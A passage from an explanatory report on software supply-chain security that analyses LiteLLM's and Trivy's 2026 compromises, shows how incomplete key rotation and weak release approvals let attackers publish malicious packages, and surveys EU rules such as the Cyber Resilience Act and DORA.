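| Pin versions | Hours | Keeps out unexpected releases | Someone has to bring in security fixes by hand |
| Delay new releases | Hours | Gives others time to notice a malicious version | Useful repairs arrive late as well |
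| Separate building from publishing | Days to weeks | Keeps the publishing key away from tests and scanners | More systems to maintain, slower releases |
| Reduce privileges | Weeks | Limits what one stolen credential can reach | Staff wait for access and ask for exceptions |
| Add an alternative | Weeks to months | Keeps the service running if the main component fails | A second set of tests and bills |
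| Replace the component | Months | Removes the old component's weaknesses | Rewriting code, and new weaknesses nobody has found yet |

Even the fastest remedy, changing a key, can go wrong. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that administrators log in with the gateway's master key, which in some installations also encrypts the stored credentials. An engineer who changes it without following the right steps can leave those credentials unreadable. The travel firm should practise the change on a replica before an emergency.

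Either pinning versions or waiting before installing new releases would have kept out October's malicious LiteLLM release, which PyPI blocked the same day. Both rules have to cover container images too, because an operator who pulled the image tagged "latest" would have received the infected one.

FutureSearch, whose engineer was among the first to flag the March attack, has described a problem caused by its habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM as a precaution. In one deployment, it chose an older version with a fault that left its billing program without any cost data, although a fixed version had been available for three weeks. The program logged that it had found no data and exited without raising an alarm. A firm that delays updates therefore needs someone to read the release notes and decide which fixes are too urgent to delay.

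The first three remedies give teams more time, but they do little to fix a pipeline where any tool can read the publishing key or to reduce dependence on a model provider with no substitute.

### Checking that a repair works

A retest should fail on the unfixed version and pass on the fixed one. If it passes on both, it doesn't detect the flaw. LiteLLM followed this rule in July 2026 by adding tests that fail on the unfixed code, after a change had made some customers' daily bills two to three times higher.

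Testers also need to check the version that people run. LiteLLM's developers fixed a memory fault on 3 September, but they put the fix in the next series of releases, not in version 1.100.0, which they declared stable two days later. Between 7 and 9 September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory and crashed. This was an ordinary bug, but a security patch can fail to reach users in the same way.

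Changes to keys and permissions need retesting as much as code changes do. Two of the worst incidents of 2026 followed unfinished repairs.

### Trivy's incomplete rotation

After the first break-in at Trivy, its team replaced credentials on 1 March but did not revoke all the old ones at once. Aqua Security later said that the attackers might have been able to see the new ones. An invented timetable shows how:

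| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The intruder holds token A, which can read the pipeline's other secrets. |
| 10:00 | The team replaces the publishing token, B, with B2. |
| 10:30 | The intruder uses A to copy B2. |
| 11:00 | The team revokes A. |

At 11:00 the intruder can still publish with B2, even though both original tokens no longer work and the team could truthfully report that it had replaced everything.

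According to BoostSecurity Labs, the attackers in the real case returned on 19 March and used aqua-bot, Trivy's account for automated work, to push out the malicious release.

A safer order is to stop the pipeline, revoke every old credential, look for anything the intruder has left behind, and only then issue new ones. The project can't publish in the meantime, which is a problem if users are waiting for an urgent fix. LiteLLM accepted that delay in March. Within three days of the attack, it had paused releases and deleted or replaced the affected keys, others that Dholakia and Jaff called "adjacent", and its maintainers' accounts.

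Testers need to try every old credential to confirm that it fails, and also check when each new one was issued. The intruder may have any credential issued before the last old one stopped working. In the invented case, B2 was issued at 10:00 and A worked until 11:00, so the team has to replace B2 again. Trying only the old credentials after 11:00 would miss this problem. Checking the times takes about an hour with a complete list of credentials. The team can also rehearse a rotation on a replica, with a tester who starts with one old token and tries to read the new ones.

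### LiteLLM's second compromise

When LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, it also moved releases to a private repository. Only one account could publish, and only from a particular office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM: Gekaperte Pipeline verteilt Schadcode* (2026). Attackers still got past these controls in October.

In its first updates, LiteLLM suspected that the attackers had exploited a recently patched flaw in an internal copy of the gateway and found engineers' tokens in its logs. It has since marked those updates as partly inaccurate. Its final analysis, published on 23 October, traces the attack to a key exposed five months earlier. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) gives the details.

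| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key to its experimental tool for running AI agents. The team marks the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revokes this one. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the tool and copies a GitHub token that belongs to an owner of LiteLLM's account. |
| After 10 October | The attacker uses the owner's access to run jobs that collect secrets, and obtains two engineers' tokens. |
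| Week of 19 October | LiteLLM relaxes the laptop rule, so that any two engineers can start and approve a release. |
| 21 October | The attacker starts a release with one stolen token and approves it with another. |

The key had worked for 136 days when the attacker used it. The agent tool had an owner's token. It needed a token to propose changes to LiteLLM's code, but a limited one for a separate automated account would have been enough.

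LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could ship daily bug fixes to customers. The change must have looked modest, since every release still needed two people.

The new rule protected against one careless or dishonest engineer. If each engineer's token had an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing both would be 0.01%. But the attacker already had a way to collect engineers' tokens, so the second theft was not independent of the first. GitHub recorded a request from one account and an approval from another, although the same intruder controlled both. The approval could have been a real check only if it had required something the intruder couldn't copy from GitHub, such as a physical key or a particular laptop.

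Even that might not have been enough, because the attacker also used the owner's token to switch off protections on the release code, according to IT-Administrator. An approval rule is weak if the account it restricts can change the rule.

LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious package. But according to Help Net Security, the container image's build record gave its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that isn't in the real name, "BerriAI/litellm". A program that checked for the exact name could have rejected the image.

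Each weakness had a fairly simple retest.

| Weakness | Retest | What it would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| The exposed master key | Try the key the day after marking it for revocation | It still worked |
| The owner's token in the agent tool | Take over a replica of the tool and list what its token can change | Every repository |
| Approval by any two engineers | Give one tester two dummy engineers' tokens and ask for a marked release to a private registry | One person could publish alone |
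| The lookalike source | Direct a replica of the pipeline to a repository with a similar name | The pipeline would build and sign the wrong code |

The first test takes a minute and would have caught the problem in May. The third test would have been useful only in the few days between the rule change and the attack, so an annual test would almost certainly have missed that window. A firm should retest its release process whenever it relaxes a rule, even for a week.

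LiteLLM later replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which each build obtains a short-lived certificate. An attacker can no longer steal a permanent signing key, but keyless signing would not have stopped the October release, because the attacker made the official pipeline sign it. The company also announced on 2 November that it was changing how often it releases and testing a version with long-term support. Fewer urgent releases may be the more useful change, since the demand for daily fixes led the company to relax the laptop rule.

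### Who can oblige a supplier to act

A red team can recommend that a supplier make a repair but can't require it. In Europe, three kinds of rules give others that power.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the Union to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of the problem and give more detail within 72 hours. For a flaw, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour report. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

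An incident that could put malicious code into a product counts as severe, so the October release of LiteLLM fits the definition. Whether the duty applied to LiteLLM depends on how the Act treats its free and paid versions. Even if it did, it would not have helped in May, because an exposed key that nobody is known to have used is not yet a severe incident.

Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and keep a bill of materials. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in somebody else's component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written, which could save projects such as Starlette some work. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties don't apply to volunteers who make no money from their software, and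 foundations that support open-source projects have lighter ones. The Act often won't cover a model that customers use only as an online service.

Financial supervisors can oversee some suppliers directly. Under DORA, the EU's financial authorities can designate technology suppliers as critical, demand information from them and inspect them. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can fine a supplier that refuses information or an inspection, but they can only recommend a particular repair, which the supplier may decline if it explains why. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service, a threat that works best when the banks can switch to another supplier. Britain has had similar rules since January 2025,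 but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury designates it.

Everyone else has to rely on contracts. Since 17 January 2025, DORA has required financial firms' contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of access and audit, help during incidents, and a transition period if the service ends. Other customers can ask for similar terms. For a shared AI supplier, the most useful additions would be a deadline for reporting exposed keys, proof that the supplier has revoked them, and a retest after any major change to its release process.

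The travel firm might get those terms from the company that hosts its model, particularly if other customers ask for them too. But the firm has no contract with Starlette's maintainer, and the library's licence disclaims any warranty. If the maintainer doesn't release a patch, the firm can write one, pay someone else to write it, or stop using the library.
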